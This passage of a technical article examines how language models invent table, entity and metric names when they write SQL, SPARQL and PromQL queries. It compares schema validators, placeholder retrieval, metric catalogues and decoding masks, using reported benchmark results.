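5. Otherwise, it sends the model a list of the wrong columns along with the real columns of each table, and repeats the check. It allows at most two such rounds.

The full system also chooses which tables to describe in the prompt. On the 500 Oracle questions, GPT-4o-mini got 276 right without correction. Automatic corrections added 22 more and repairs by the model added 15, for a total of 313, or 62.6%.

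A handwritten description of the whole schema, with no validator, had already produced 310 right answers. The system cut the number of queries that failed to run from 25 to 13 but hardly changed the number of right answers. Its main advantage is that nobody has to maintain the description. It is not fully automatic, though, because the researchers wrote the keyword lists for choosing tables, and they knew the test database when they did so. An earlier version of the system, which sometimes left out a table the query needed, got only 292 right.

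Another 174 queries ran but returned the wrong result. A program compared each result with the correct one, which a real tool could not normally do, and told the model that its answer was wrong, with hints such as the expected number of rows. The model then had one chance to revise each query and corrected none of the 174. Error messages can help a model correct a name, but in this test it failed to correct its reasoning even when told that the result was wrong.

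### Placeholders that a program replaces

A model can't invent an identifier if it never writes one. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, let the model describe each entity and relation in words and have a program look up the identifiers afterwards. For the question "Who was Albert Einstein's spouse?", the model would write something like this (in slightly simplified notation):

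```
select ?x where { entity0 relation0 ?x }
entity0   = Albert Einstein: German-born theoretical physicist
relation0 = spouse: the person someone is married to
```

The program first looks for an entity labelled "Albert Einstein". If it finds none, or more than one, it picks the entity whose label and description are closest in meaning to the model's text. It does the same for the relation, then inserts the identifiers:

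```
select ?x where { wd:Q937 wdt:P26 ?x }
```

Sharma and colleagues compared this with direct generation and with ordinary retrieval, which searches for identifiers before the model writes the query. The search works better afterwards because the model's short description resembles the stored labels more closely than the user's question does. On LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikidata, the share of queries equivalent to the reference query was as follows:

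| Model | Direct | Ordinary retrieval | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, trained | 37.8% | 67.0% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.8% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o, 25 examples in the prompt | 2.8% | 27.2% | 51.2% |

Averaged over three test sets, 75% of directly generated queries contained an invented identifier, compared with 9% for ordinary retrieval and almost none for placeholders. The 75% figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted an identifier as invented if it was missing from the program's memory, which held only the identifiers used in the dataset. A real Wikidata identifier from outside the dataset would count as invented.

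The placeholder method always inserts an identifier from its memory, but it may be the wrong one. On QALD-10, a harder set of questions, GPT-4o's queries contained exactly the right entities 65.5% of the time with placeholders and 74.6% with ordinary retrieval. Its answers were still somewhat better with placeholders (F1 of 51.2 against 46.5).

Unlike a plain closed list, this method lets the program refuse to answer when even the closest entry is not similar enough to the model's description. Sharma and colleagues tested this by deleting entities from the memory. A stricter similarity threshold led to more correct refusals but fewer correct answers to questions that the remaining entries could answer. They found the best balance at a threshold of about 0.85.

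The lookup takes under two milliseconds per identifier, while Llama takes about 0.9 seconds to write a query. Adding irrelevant entries to make the entity memory nine times larger reduced the share of matching queries by about 4%. That is encouraging for larger databases, although Wikidata is far larger than even the expanded memory.

### A catalogue of metrics

Monitoring systems have a similar problem with metric names, because a moderately sized installation can have more than 5,000 of them. *From Natural Language to PromQL* (Sisodia, 2026) describes a system that takes the choice of metric almost entirely away from the language model. It relies on a catalogue of about 2,000 metrics in 17 categories, which gives each metric a type, a description and up to 12 search terms. When the system starts, it compares the catalogue with the live Prometheus server, removes metrics that no longer exist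 and adds new ones.

For each question, the system classifies what the user wants, such as an average or a trend, and works out the time range. It then scores the metrics in the relevant categories and puts the best one into a query template. For "How has GPU temperature changed over the last 6 hours?", it produces:

```
avg_over_time(DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_TEMP[6h])
```

Finding a metric takes about 1.1 seconds with the catalogue and 3.7 seconds when the system has to query Prometheus for each candidate. Sisodia doesn't report how often the queries are correct. The closest comparison in the paper is PromCopilot, an earlier system built on a graph of services and metrics, which scored 69.1% with GPT-4 on its own 280 questions.

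Most of the failures Sisodia saw in use involved real names used wrongly. The system picks a plausible metric that the user didn't mean, or combines the right metric with the wrong function. It also writes wrong label filters, which the catalogue of metric names doesn't cover.

Templates can also change a question's meaning. In one example, a user asks "What is the TTFT for my vLLM deployment?", where TTFT is the time a language model takes to produce its first token. The resulting query returns the 95th percentile over the past hour, which the user didn't ask for. Someone who expected a typical value would get a much higher number and might not realize why.

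### What a check can miss

Filters and repair loops work only if something detects the error. Zhang and colleagues point out that retrying can't help with silent errors in CMake, because nothing triggers a second try. The same applies when jq returns `null` for a missing field.

Treating every empty result as an error isn't a good substitute. Mishra and colleagues note that an empty result often comes from an overly strict condition but can also be the right answer. When it is the right answer, a repair loop might keep changing the query until it returns something.

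Checking names before running the query avoids this problem, but the check has to identify the names correctly. The Oracle validator uses text patterns instead of a full parser. It skips names that come from subqueries and common table expressions, and it can't fully handle nested queries or names in quotation marks. It checks only columns prefixed with a table alias, so it would check `O.ORDERDATE` but not a bare `ORDERDATE`, and it doesn't check for invented functions.

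Automatic corrections can introduce new errors. The validator also matches the name the model wrote to any real column that ends with an underscore followed by that name. If a table had the fields `source_ip` and `dest_ip`, both would match `ip`. The published rule doesn't specify how to choose between them, so a rewrite could pick the wrong field and turn a visible error into a silent one.

A mask needs the same information about aliases and scope as a checker. If that information is incomplete and a checker can't identify a legal name, it can let the name through for the database to accept or reject, as the Oracle validator does. But a mask has to allow or forbid the name before the model writes it, so missing information either blocks a correct query or lets an invented name through.

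### When to use a mask, and what to combine it with

Masking requires a provider that supports it and a grammar that fits the dialect. A developer may therefore have to choose between a strong model without a mask and a weaker one with it. When the models in the web-service test wrote whole requests, GPT-4o without help beat the best open model with only a mask, by 58% to 50%. When they wrote only the arguments, the masked open model won by 72% to 59%. A developer would have to test both options on the actual task.

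A mask may also be unnecessary. If a program inserts every identifier from a catalogue, the model cannot invent names, although it could still get the syntax wrong. In the Oracle experiment, 187 of the 500 final queries were wrong, but only 13 of those failed to run, so even a perfect mask would have fixed little. Better reasoning about joins and totals would have helped far more. Where errors are visible and a person reads each query before running it, a schema in the prompt and a second try may be enough.

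The case for a mask is stronger when queries run without review, when the system doesn't report unknown names, or when a small model is using an unfamiliar dialect. Putting the schema in the prompt is still worthwhile. A check after execution can then look for other problems, such as queries that time out.

If the mask applies from the start, nobody learns that the model would otherwise have grouped by the missing field `country`. A developer could instead let the model write a first draft without the mask and check its names against the schema. If they all exist and the query parses, the program can use the draft, since greedy decoding with an exact mask would have produced the same query. If a name is missing, the program can record it, then either generate the query again with the mask or ask the user what they meant. The drawback is that faulty drafts need a second generation.
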